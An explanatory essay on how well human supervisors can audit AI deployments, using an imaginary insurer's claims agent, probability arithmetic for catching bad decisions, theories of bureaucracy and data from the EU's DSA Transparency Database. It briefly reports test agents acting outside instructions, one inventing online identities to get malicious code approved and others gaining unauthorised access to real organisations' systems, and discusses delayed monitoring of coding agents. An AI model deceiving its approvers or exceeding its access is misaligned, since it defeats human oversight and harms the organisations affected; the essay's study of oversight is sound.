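# Which AI deployments human supervisors can audit, and how far AI decisions can be observed

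## What it means to observe an AI decision

Organisations use AI systems to approve payments, screen job applicants, answer customers and change software, and somebody has to answer for the results. One way to do so is an audit, which examines past decisions against a stated standard, such as the terms of an insurance policy or a law against discrimination. Auditors have long examined the work of clerks and ordinary software. AI systems are harder to audit because they can make more decisions than any staff could read, and because some of those decisions leave no record that an auditor can reach. How much harder depends on the deployment, meaning an AI system in a particular setting with its tools, users and operators. A system that makes forty decisions a week in one office by a written rule poses few difficulties, while one that makes a million judgement calls on other people's devices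 may be impossible to audit.

An imaginary motor insurer has handed its smaller claims to an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction between them. When a customer reports a dented door, the agent reads the report, looks up the policy, asks for photographs, estimates the repair cost and compares the claim with known fraud patterns. It then pays the claim, refuses it, or passes it to a human claims handler.

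### What counts as a decision

A decision is any output or action of an AI system that settles something. An agent that handles insurance claims makes several decisions before it pays or refuses a claim. It may accept two blurry photographs as sufficient, or treat a dent as older than the policy. Each of these choices can be wrong on its own, and each can change what the customer receives.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a system that only recommends has already made decisions, because it has chosen which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them. The EDPS's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody, but in practice they frequently followed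 the rating. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were acting alone when people rely on its recommendations that heavily. By the same reasoning, a handler's signature on every refusal does not make the insurer's refusals purely human decisions.

The choice of unit also changes the figures that an insurer can report. If the agent makes six consequential choices on each of 1,000 claims a day, and a handler checks the final outcome of 50 claims, the handler has reviewed 5 per cent of claims but under 1 per cent of decisions. To check the earlier steps, a reviewer needs evidence of them, which can come from the agent's actions or its reasoning trace. The actions are its outputs and its tool calls, which are the instructions it sends to other software, such as the payment system. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. *Evidence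 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for a second language model to review the actions, the trace, or both.

### Who the supervisors are

A supervisor is a person or body responsible for checking an AI system's decisions, and the claims agent has several, with access to different information. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It has the policy, the photographs, the payment record, any later complaint and whatever log (a stored record of what a system received, did and produced) its software keeps. The provider, the company that developed and supplies the system, may hold the model's text inputs and outputs, but would not normally learn if a garage later found the damage to be worse. An insurance regulator sees complaints and whatever it has the power to demand, while an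 outside auditor sees what the client gives it access to.

Assessors and the company they assess negotiate how much the assessors can see. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would place assessors inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, was to receive selected models, training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics thought the access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that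 assessors may ask to speak to more staff. The kind of record matters as much as the amount, because a file of flagged behaviour is good evidence of how a company handles what it notices but much weaker evidence of what it missed.

### Before, during and after

Supervisors can check an AI decision before it takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. Checking beforehand means approving each decision, as when a handler signs each refusal before the letter goes out. *AI Oversight Isn't a Yes-or-No Question*, by the consultancy Datos Insights, gives the example of an insurance underwriter who reviews an AI-generated risk score before issuing a quote, and describes this arrangement as high in control but slow and expensive. While the system is running, people or software can monitor it continuously. Afterwards, supervisors can audit its decisions.

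Writers divide human oversight into stages differently. The EDPS counts approval of a single output as "real-time" oversight, because the system is already in use when the human intervenes, and considers this the stage at which people can make the most difference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also counts a radiologist's correction of an AI-generated report on a particular patient as real-time oversight. Approval therefore comes after the organisation has put the system into use but before the decision takes effect.

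Incidents from the summer of 2026 show how monitoring differs from audit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity tests when agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI began acting outside their instructions. One agent invented online identities to win human approval for malicious code. The British AI minister told The Indian Express that August that AISI had noticed the activity and stopped it quickly. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found three cases in which its models had already gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to that summer's incidents in a statement from the centre, warning that detection after the fact would not be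 enough.

That seems right for break-ins. For claims, it depends on whether the insurer can undo the mistake. The insurer can write off a small overpayment found a month later. But if the agent refused a valid claim, the customer may have gone that month without a car, and paying the claim late makes up for only part of the harm.

Monitoring can also happen so late that it works as an audit. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic monitored the coding agents they use internally. At OpenAI the review came about 30 minutes after the activity, so a warning could arrive after colleagues had accepted the agent's code. If the insurer's payments clear in seconds, a monitor with the same delay can't stop the payment it flags, though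 it may stop later ones.

### Seeing and being able to stop

A supervisor may be able to observe an AI system's decisions without being able to intervene in them, or the reverse. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) bases its account of supervision on this difference. It uses "control" for operational measures, taken before or during a system's operation, that aim to prevent failures, and "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, that aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. In the insurer's payment software, a limit that blocks any transfer above £2,000 is control, while a monthly reading of closed claims is oversight. The reading prevents failures only if someone uses it to change the limit, retrain the agent or stop the agent from deciding refusals. Manheim and Homewood state explicitly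 that oversight meant to prevent harm needs to act through a control.

An automated system can be controlled without a human observing it. A car's automated fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, and engineers keep it safe by specifying its limits in advance. This works because they can describe every relevant situation beforehand. They can't be sure of doing that for a claims agent that reads free text and photographs.

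Supervisors may also be able to observe a system without having the power to change it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list of four things that an effective human overseer needs, including "epistemic access", meaning an understanding of what the system is doing, and "causal power", the ability to change it. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the person, who may understand the system and be able to stop it but still be too tired or indifferent to use that knowledge or power.

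Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the *sine qua non* of all oversight. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines the "monitorability" of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A companion piece, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines it more bluntly as the extent to which monitors can catch the system. AISI had judged in May that existing oversight techniques largely worked on the systems of the day. By December, its tests indicated that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

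However, monitorability mainly describes the AI system rather than the organisation using it. For example, an insurer could buy a very monitorable agent and keep no log of its work.

### The chance of catching a bad decision

A supervisor catches a bad decision after the event only if three things happen in turn. The decision must leave a record that the supervisor can open, someone must examine that record, and the person examining it must see that the decision was bad. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given that":

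P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(examined | recorded) × P(recognised | recorded and examined)

This holds for any deployment, as long as each term refers to bad decisions. The trouble is that nobody knows in advance which decisions are bad, so supervisors fall back on rates they can measure or estimate. Coverage is the share of all decisions that leave a record the supervisor can open. The review rate is the share of recorded decisions that someone examines. The recognition rate is the chance that a reviewer who examines a bad decision sees that it is bad. If the three steps are independent of one another and of whether a decision is bad (apart from recognition, which concerns bad decisions only), and if reviewers pick records at random, the formula becomes:

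chance of catching a bad decision = coverage × review rate × recognition rate

Suppose that 95 per cent of the insurer's claims decisions reach the log, that handlers read a random 5 per cent of those, and that a handler who reads a bad one spots the fault six times in ten. The chance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0285, or 2.85 per cent. Out of 1,000 bad decisions, 950 enter the log, handlers read about 48 of them, and they recognise 28 or 29. (A fault that the agent repeats across thousands of claims is far easier to find, since a sample needs to hit it only once or twice.)

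| Change to the insurer's arrangements | Calculation | Chance of catching a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.6 | 2.85% |
| Every decision reaches the log | 1 × 0.05 × 0.6 | 3.00% |
| Handlers recognise every bad decision they read | 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 | 4.75% |
| Handlers read twice as many | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.6 | 5.70% |
| Handlers read everything in the log | 0.95 × 1 × 0.6 | 57.0% |

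Because the factors multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, but some have more room for improvement than others. On these figures, perfect logging would gain the insurer almost nothing, and handlers who recognized every bad decision they read would gain it less than doubling the review rate would. The review rate is therefore the factor to work on, although raising it takes staff time. If the insurer reviewed every logged decision, recognition would become the main limit, since handlers would still miss four in ten of the bad ones.

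Coverage also needs watching because the assumption of independence may be false. The missing 5 per cent may be claims that customers settled by telephone, where the agent misheard them and the software kept no transcript. If half of all bad decisions fall in that gap, the first factor for bad decisions is 0.5 instead of 0.95, and the chance of catching one drops to 1.5 per cent, even though the insurer would still report 95 per cent coverage.

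A published figure for "coverage" may also refer to a different link in the chain. OpenAI says its monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but another AI model read that traffic. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week, Help Net Security reports. Neither number can go into the formula as a human review rate without more information. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the links in its list of what an outside evaluator should test at an AI developer. It treats whether monitors run in every internal deployment as one claim and whether those monitors would detect an agent acting against its developer as another.

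Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar product, "Coverage × Detection × Remediation", as a simple measure when no better one exists. Their last factor adds intervention to the measure. If the insurer corrects four out of five of the errors its handlers recognise, it corrects 2.28 per cent of bad decisions.

Besides reading more, reviewers can raise the middle factor by choosing records with warning signs, such as a photograph that has appeared in an earlier claim. The factor is then the share of bad decisions among the records they choose, out of all recorded bad decisions, and this can be far larger than the share of all decisions they read. Suppose the handlers still read 5 per cent of the log but pick the most suspicious records, and these contain 60 per cent of the recorded bad decisions. If handlers are as good at recognising faults in these cases as in others, the chance of catching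 a bad decision becomes 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 34.2 per cent, twelve times the earlier figure for the same amount of reading. Targeting can also lower the chance if it looks for the wrong fault. In a deployment whose real fault is wrongful refusal, a screen for overpayments might put only 1 per cent of the recorded bad decisions in front of the handlers, and the chance would fall to 0.57 per cent.

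NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes a monitoring system that hedges against this. A first layer of cheap automated checks flags suspicious activity for an AI reviewer, and OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of what the first layer let through. (Some activity, including internal traffic from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, goes straight to the reviewer because of how sensitive the first-layer checks are.) If the insurer did the same with human handlers, it would nearly double their reading and raise the chance of catching a bad decision only from 34.2 to 35.3 per cent. But the handlers would also see some of the claims that the screen passes, which could show the insurer that it has been screening for the wrong thing.

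## How frequency, dispersal and discretion limit review

Three properties of a deployment make bad decisions harder to catch, and each mainly lowers one factor in the chance of catching them. Frequency, the number of decisions made in a given time, lowers the review rate. An insurer that decides 1,000 motor claims a day can have people read a twentieth of them, but it would need a far larger staff to read the same share of a million claims a week. Dispersal, how far decisions and their records are spread over places, devices and organisations, lowers coverage. The insurer would struggle to review claims at all if other companies held half of the evidence. Discretion, how much a decision depends on judgement that no fixed rule settles, lowers the recognition rate. The insurer would learn less from reading claims if most of them depended on judgement.

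### Frequency and reviewers' hours

A person can read only so many records in a week, so the number of reviewers an organisation needs grows in step with the number of decisions:

reviewers = decisions per week × review rate × hours per review ÷ review hours per reviewer

The formula applies when every decision leaves a record. If some do not, its first term should count only the recorded ones. A reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week, at ten minutes a decision, can review 180 decisions a week.

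| Decisions per week | Review rate | Minutes per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 10 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 10 | 278 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 10 | 5,556 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 2 | 56 |

Many companies could find 28 reviewers, but very few would hire 5,556. If the 28 stay on while the deployment grows from 5,000 decisions a week to a million, their review rate falls from 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With a recognition rate of 0.6, the chance of catching a bad decision drops from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent, even though the AI system and the reviewers perform as well as before. A supervisor who only wants to estimate how common errors are needs far fewer readings, but such sampling does little to help the customers whose cases nobody reads.

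Managers who can't hire more reviewers may shorten the reviews instead. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens, Lipsky (1980) notes that housing inspectors could appear more productive by inspecting more premises in less time and to a lower standard. Reviewers of AI decisions could meet a quota in the same way. Shorter reviews may still be worthwhile. Cutting each review from ten minutes to two lets the same staff read five times as many decisions, so they would catch more bad ones unless the share they recognized fell to less than a fifth of what it was. But they would tend to miss the faults that take ten minutes to find, such as a repair estimate that looks correct until the reviewer reads a clause on page 14 of the policy.

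A weekly average also hides busy days. The 28 reviewers read about 1,000 decisions each working day. If a hailstorm brings in 2,000 claims on Monday, they finish Monday's claims on Tuesday evening. That delay hardly matters for an audit, but an insurer that requires a human signature before each refusal must either keep customers waiting or employ enough reviewers for its busiest day.

### Dispersal and missing parts of the record

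Suppose that the insurer no longer handles a claim alone. The customer's own AI assistant reports the damage, the insurer's agent checks the policy, an outside firm's software prices the repair, a garage chain's booking system chooses the garage, and a payment company screens the transfer for fraud. Each of the five organisations keeps its part of the record with probability 0.9, and a reviewer needs all five parts to follow what happened. If the losses are independent, the chance that the reviewer can follow a given claim is

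0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

With five organisations, about 41 claims in 100 have a gap somewhere in their records, even though each organisation can truthfully report that it keeps 90 per cent of its records. With ten, only 35 per cent of claims would have a complete record. For 95 per cent of claims to have a complete record, each of five organisations would have to keep about 99 per cent of its records.

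The losses may well not be independent. If all five organisations lose the same claims, perhaps because they delete files for the same reason, up to 90 per cent of claims could have a complete record. If no two organisations lose the same claim, the figure falls to 50 per cent. The insurer can't tell from its own log where in this range the true figure lies.

How much a gap matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. The insurer's ledger may be enough to show that it paid £900 for a £400 repair. But the reviewer needs the pricing firm's records to find out whether the pricing software misread the photograph or the insurer's agent sent the wrong one.

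That firm may have the records but refuse to share them. Every claim would then be missing one part, and the insurer could not follow any of them from end to end. Goldsmith and Yang (2024), in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, a paper on AI in public administration, list the oversight of "nested algorithmic supply chains" among the critical challenges for governments that adopt AI. Even when every firm shares its records, review takes longer. If collecting and matching five sets of records turns a ten-minute review into an hour's work, full review of 5,000 decisions a week requires 167 reviewers instead of 28.

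Complaints can make up for some of the missing records, because the people affected know things that the log does not contain. But dispersal weakens complaints too. The clients of public agencies are mostly isolated from one another, as Lipsky observes, and people who can't compare their treatment with anyone else's tend to resign themselves to poor service. A customer whose claim the agent refuses has no way of knowing that it refused every other owner of the same model of car for the same mistaken reason.

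### Discretion and the missing verdict

A reviewer may have the whole record and still be unable to say whether the decision was right. Suppose the agent refuses an insurance claim because it takes rust in a dent as a sign that the damage is older than the policy. The reviewer has the photographs, the policy and the agent's reasoning trace. One experienced handler might accept the refusal, while another might point out that the car had spent a wet month by the sea, where a recent dent could have rusted. They would be reading the same file, and it doesn't contain enough evidence to show which of them is right.

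Pritchett and Woolcock (2004) trace this difficulty to the information that a decision rests on. Their paper, *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem*, is about the failure of public services in developing countries. They call a service discretionary to the extent that its providers must base decisions on information that is important but "inherently imperfectly specified and incomplete". The right decision depends on conditions that are hard to assess either beforehand or afterwards, so it is very hard to monitor whether the provider made it. Better logging can't solve this, because a log can't contain information that nobody had, such as the age of the dent.

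Writing more rules can make review harder. Lipsky found that most American welfare departments had vast, constantly changing regulations, and that staff could not be expected to follow more than the basic ones. He argues that rules impede supervision when they are so numerous and contradictory that people can only enforce them selectively. A reviewer may then be able to find rules that support either paying or refusing in the same case.

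Reviewers cannot always judge decisions by their results either. Lipsky gives the example of a job-training programme that finds work for 40 per cent of its trainees. That is an excellent result if the trainees were the people least likely to find work, but a poor one if the programme picked the most employable. To judge it, a reviewer would have to know how many trainees would have found jobs anyway. Similarly, an insurer that refuses a suspicious claim seldom learns whether the customer was cheating, because an honest customer may also tire of the correspondence and give up.

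Supervisors who can't judge quality tend to count something else, and the people they supervise change how they work to improve the count. Lipsky cites the sociologist Peter Blau's study of an employment agency that began to evaluate its counsellors by their placement rate. The counsellors then focused on clients who were easy to place and neglected the others. Similarly, if the insurer judges its software agent by how few refusals customers appeal against, and adjusts the agent to improve that figure, it may end up with one that refuses the customers least likely to appeal.

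Adding reviewers does little to solve these problems. If the recognition rate for judgement calls is 0.2, reading every record in a log with 95 per cent coverage catches 19 per cent of the bad decisions, compared with 57 per cent if the rate is 0.6. Where competent people disagree about whether a decision was bad, the recognition rate has no clear meaning until the supervisor chooses a standard.

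### Older theories of supervision

Governments faced these problems with human officials long before they had AI systems. *Bureaucracy* (Wilson, 1989) draws on studies of American agencies, from the Postal Service to the Central Intelligence Agency, and sorts agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and its results. Managers can observe both in a production agency, only the work in a procedural agency, only the results in a craft agency, and neither in a coping agency. An army can change from one kind to another. In peacetime, its commanders can watch every exercise but can't tell whether the troops would win a war. In wartime, they find out who won but can no longer observe much of what their units do.

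Wilson wrote about government agencies, but AI deployments can be sorted in the same way:

| Kind | Can supervisors see the work? | Can they see the results? | An AI deployment of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An agent matches invoices to orders in a company's own accounts |
| Procedural | Yes | No | A chatbot gives pension advice that may prove good or bad in 30 years |
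| Craft | No | Yes | A coding agent speeds up a program in more steps than anyone reads |
| Coping | No | No | A tutoring app advises pupils on their own phones |

Supervisors can also recognise a bad decision by its results, when those are visible. An engineer can time the program and run tests on it without reading the agent's changes. But these checks find only the faults that someone thought to test for. A program can run faster and pass every test while containing a security hole that the agent introduced.

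A result may also be visible without anyone knowing who caused it. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* classifies more than 20,000 objectives that American federal agencies set themselves between 2000 and 2012. It counts an objective as observable only if the agency's own activities directly explain whether it met the objective, and as unobservable if success depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions. The tutoring app belongs in the coping row by that test, even if the school publishes every pupil's marks, because teachers, parents and pupils also affect the marks.

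Pritchett and Woolcock combine discretion with something close to frequency. They call a service transaction-intensive if it requires many transactions, nearly always with some face-to-face contact. A small committee can plan a month of school lunches in one meeting, but cooking and serving them takes many people every day. They use the term policies for decisions that are discretionary but few, which "10 smart people" can handle. Programmes involve many transactions with little discretion in each, so staff can follow a script. Practices are both discretionary and transaction-intensive, and Pritchett and Woolcock think they give even the most capable administrator the most trouble.

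All three can occur within one service. In welfare, officials set the criteria for a benefit (a policy), send payments to people who qualify (a programme) and decide the marginal cases (a practice). The insurer's deployment also includes all three. Its directors can spend a day debating how suspicious a claim must be before the agent refuses it, and ordinary software can check payments for standard windscreens against a price list. But the agent may have to judge whether a customer's account of an accident is credible hundreds of times a day. Reviewers can read only a fraction of those judgements and will often be unsure about the ones they read, so the review rate and the recognition rate are both low.

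Pritchett and Woolcock argue that practices are incompatible with large-scale, routine administration. They point out that most law firms, medical practices and household contractors are small compared with the national market. AI systems remove this limit on size. A single model can judge the credibility of a million accident reports a week, so an organisation can now run a practice on the scale of a programme without having found a way to supervise it.

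Lipsky, the most pessimistic of these writers, argues that bureaucratic accountability is "virtually impossible" to achieve among lower-level workers with a high degree of discretion, at least for the quality of their work. One reason he gives is that the work has ambiguous goals and unmeasurable results, which is still true when an AI system does it. He also argues that workers want to keep their autonomy and resist attempts to measure them, which may not be true of AI systems.

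### How AI systems differ from officials

Lipsky argues that to hold its staff to account through incentives and sanctions, an agency must at least know what it wants them to do, know how to measure their performance, be able to compare them with one another, and have sanctions that can discipline them. AI changes what an insurer, for example, can measure, compare and correct, but it does not help the insurer decide whether it cares more about preventing fraud or about paying honest customers quickly.

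AI systems often write records as they work. An agent's software can store every document it opened and every instruction it sent to the payment system, whereas a teacher leaves almost no account of a lesson, and principals rarely visit classrooms, usually with enough notice for the teacher to prepare a lesson for the visit. The agent's records help supervisors, but even a complete record can mislead. Lipsky describes American veterans' hospitals that were allowed to treat outpatients only to prepare them for an expected admission. Doctors who thought the rule wrong seem to have listed patients as awaiting admission so that they could treat them. Few of these patients ever entered the hospital, and when the authorities allowed outpatient treatment, the number on the list at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months. An auditor who read the files one at a time could easily have missed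 the practice. An agent also writes its own reasoning trace, which may leave out what actually determined the decision. Supervisors can check the trace against records that other software makes of the agent's actions.

Supervisors can also run an AI system again on the same case. A human handler who receives the same file twice may remember it, but a copy of the agent with no access to its earlier work will treat it as new. Many AI systems give varying answers to identical inputs, so repeated runs show how stable a decision is. If the agent would refuse a certain claim three times in ten, a single rerun would probably approve it, and the reviewer might dismiss the original refusal as a one-off. Ten reruns would produce three refusals on average, with less than a 3 per cent chance of producing none. The reviewer could then change only the customer's postcode, run the claim ten more times and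 compare the results. The comparison is valid only if the insurer uses the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same replies from other software, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time a complaint arrives.

Reruns are especially useful for discretionary decisions, since a reviewer who can't say whether a refusal was right may still be able to show that the agent treats like cases differently. Goldsmith and Yang suggest a similar check on human officials, in which software could compare fines or arrests across groups of people. Supervisors could then see more of what officials do without taking away the officials' discretion. Their argument is conceptual, supported by diagrams rather than trial results, and it concerns AI that assists officials. For tasks that need a high degree of discretion, they expect AI to supply and simplify information while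 people continue to make the decisions. A consistency check is still possible where the AI system makes the judgement itself, but it is a low standard, because an agent that disbelieves everybody would pass.

Copies of one model also share its faults, which makes those faults both easier to find and more damaging. If 2 per cent of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims depend on a certain clause, and one of a hundred human handlers misreads it, the insurer makes about six wrong decisions in 30 days, compared with 600 if its agent misreads it. A single change to the agent's instructions may correct every later decision, whereas a manager would have to find and retrain the one mistaken handler. People also share faults, though to a lesser degree. Lipsky reports that colleagues tend to echo officials' prejudices about clients rather than contradict them.

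AI systems can work around their supervisors too, like the agent that invented online identities to get its malicious code approved. Disciplining an agent makes little sense, but the deployer can restrict what it can do, and the provider can retrain it.

These corrections have to come quickly, because an AI system can keep making decisions at night and on weekends, when its reviewers are not working. At a million decisions a week, a misreading that affects 2 per cent of cases produces 20,000 bad decisions a week, or about 119 an hour if they are spread evenly around the clock. In the ten minutes a reviewer takes to read one of them, the system makes about twenty more bad decisions.

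## Deployments in which most decisions can be reviewed

Some hospitals and lenders use AI systems whose output takes effect only after a reviewer has signed it. In other deployments, the system acts first, sometimes millions of times a day, but supervisors can still find out much of what it did because a law or the software itself ensures that decisions are recorded.

### Work that a professional signs

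One AI note-taker records a medical consultation, with the patient's permission, and writes up the notes. If it predicts that the patient needs a referral, it also drafts the letter. The doctor reviews and edits every note before it enters the patient's chart, and every letter before it goes out. The health service holds the record. Reviewing every note is manageable because the volume is low. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day and spends two minutes on each note needs 50 minutes a day. The doctor was also in the room, so can compare the notes with what the patient said.

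A supervisor who later opens the chart sees less than the doctor did. The signature doesn't show how carefully the doctor read the notes, and if the software keeps only the final version, nobody can tell which sentences the AI system wrote or how often doctors correct it. Omissions are even harder to find. If the notes leave out a symptom and the health service has deleted the recording, nothing in the chart shows that the symptom is missing.

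Some decisions also go unreviewed even when a person signs off on each result. In another hospital system, AI software marks suspicious areas on CT scans and gives each scan a priority score. A radiologist writes every report, but the score determines which scans the radiologist opens first. A patient with an urgent condition and a low score may wait too long, even if the report is correct. To find such cases, the hospital would have to compare the scores with the eventual diagnoses.

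Both systems appear in Fabric, a public repository of AI systems in use, which Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, built from interviews. They sent out more than 80 invitations over five months and talked to practitioners for about 45 minutes each, drawing a diagram of the workflow together as they went. Each practitioner then approved a written summary. The first release covers 20 systems, 12 of them in the public sector and eight in health care. Jorgensen and colleagues sorted them by whether a person can affect the final output:

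| Level of human oversight | How the final output comes about | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led with AI assistance | A person may use the AI output in a larger piece of work | 7 | Consultation notes |
| Human-approved | A person accepts or rejects the output, or changes the input and tries again | 5 | Loan recommendations |
| Conditionally autonomous | The system decides unless a check passes the case to a person | 4 | Car insurance claims |
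| Autonomous | The AI output is final | 4 | Physiotherapy risk reports |

In 12 of the 20 systems, a person makes the final decision on every output, but that person isn't always a supervisor. Two of the seven human-led systems are chatbots that answer questions about family courts and local government, and the member of the public who asked decides whether to rely on the answer. The classification also depends on where the workflow ends. Jorgensen and colleagues count a mental health tool as autonomous because it writes a patient report by itself, although a health professional goes through the report with the patient afterwards.

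All four autonomous systems were subject to regulation, so Jorgensen and colleagues remarked that systems with the least human oversight may be among the riskier ones. The study covered 20 systems, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The interviewers also could not verify what practitioners told them and did not test whether any of the oversight worked.

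The insurance system in Fabric resembles the imaginary insurer's claims agent. Human analysts handle complex claims. The AI system can refuse a simple claim by itself if its confidence in the refusal is above a threshold set by the company. Otherwise, an analyst decides. The analysts therefore see the low-confidence cases, but they don't see claims the system wrongly refuses with high confidence unless the customer appeals. Jorgensen and colleagues list these wrong refusals as the system's main risk.

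### Content moderation

Online platforms remove or restrict far too many posts, videos and product listings for a person to approve each decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts something a user has uploaded must send the user a "statement of reasons". It must also send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search. Outsiders can see only the part of the platform's record that the law makes public.

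In early September 2026 the home page of the database, which the European Commission runs, listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The platforms reported that software had made 43 per cent of the decisions without human involvement. Reading every statement would require about 820,000 people, if each statement took ten minutes and each person read for 30 hours a week. Brandes (2026) reports in *Record Sufficiency* that the number of statements listed had passed 4.7 billion by 16 November. Much of this volume has little to do with speech. Google Shopping alone withdraws hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Maynard's set of monthly charts, *DSA Transparency Database*.

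The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes the database's fixed set of fields. Each statement must give the type of content, a category such as scams or animal welfare, the restriction, and whether the platform imposed it because the content was illegal or because it broke the platform's terms. The platform must also describe the facts it relied on, in up to 5,000 characters, and explain why the content was illegal or broke its terms. Other fields record whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. Platforms may leave some fields blank, including the one for whether content that broke their terms was also illegal.

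The most important omission is the content. A reader may learn that a platform removed a video as hate speech, but can't watch the video to check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that researchers who need the content request data through a separate legal procedure. Statements also drop out of the search page after six months, and the Commission moves the daily files that contain them into its internal archive after 18 months.

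Every restriction on a platform requires a statement, so coverage should be 100 per cent. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci tested this for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). They collected all 630 million statements that these platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the totals in the platforms' transparency reports, which the DSA also requires. The two counts should match for restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms.

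| Platform | Restrictions in the database (millions) | Restrictions in the platform's report (millions) | Database as a share of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 107% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 | 102% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 3% |
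| YouTube (other content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.6% |
| X | none | 20.87 | 0% |

Across the platforms combined, the database held about 79 per cent as many restrictions as the reports. This is only a rough estimate of coverage, because Facebook's figure of more than 100 per cent suggests that some platforms count differently for the two publications, and a decision that a platform left out of both would not show up. Still, someone who relied on the database alone would miss nearly all the restrictions that YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn placed on users' content on their own initiative.

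Many statements arrived late. The median delay between decision and submission was about a day or less at LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube, but 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, which had submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. The fields about automation are also doubtful, and the Commission's figure of 43 per cent depends on fields like these. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because practically all of them took effect on the day the user posted the content.

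The database has had these problems from the start. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found that platforms differed in how they filled in both the mandatory and the optional fields. In *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), Tessa, Shahi and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections and found that the early concerns persisted. They had hoped to learn whether platforms moderated differently during the campaign. The reported patterns barely changed, and the researchers could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing new or the structure of the database had hidden any changes.

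The form may be part of the problem. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which gives readers very little information. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the categories with platforms' actual terms and concludes that they only partly overlap, so platforms may choose the catch-all because nothing else fits. The evidence is limited because some of it comes from an automated classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator.

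A filled field can also be uninformative. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms and had a language model grade them, checking the grades himself. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and under a stricter reading this rose to 24. One platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts. Another admitted that it had entered the decision's date as the content's date so that it could upload the statement. Both entries would pass an automatic check for blank fields. The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements come from a single day.

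Users can make up for part of what the database lacks, because they know what they posted. Platforms reviewed 165 million decisions through their internal appeal systems in the DSA's first two years and reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is about 226,000 appeals a day, or roughly 1 per cent of the daily number of statements in 2026, though the periods differ, so this only indicates scale. The reversal rate is a poor guide to the other 99 per cent, since users are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong.

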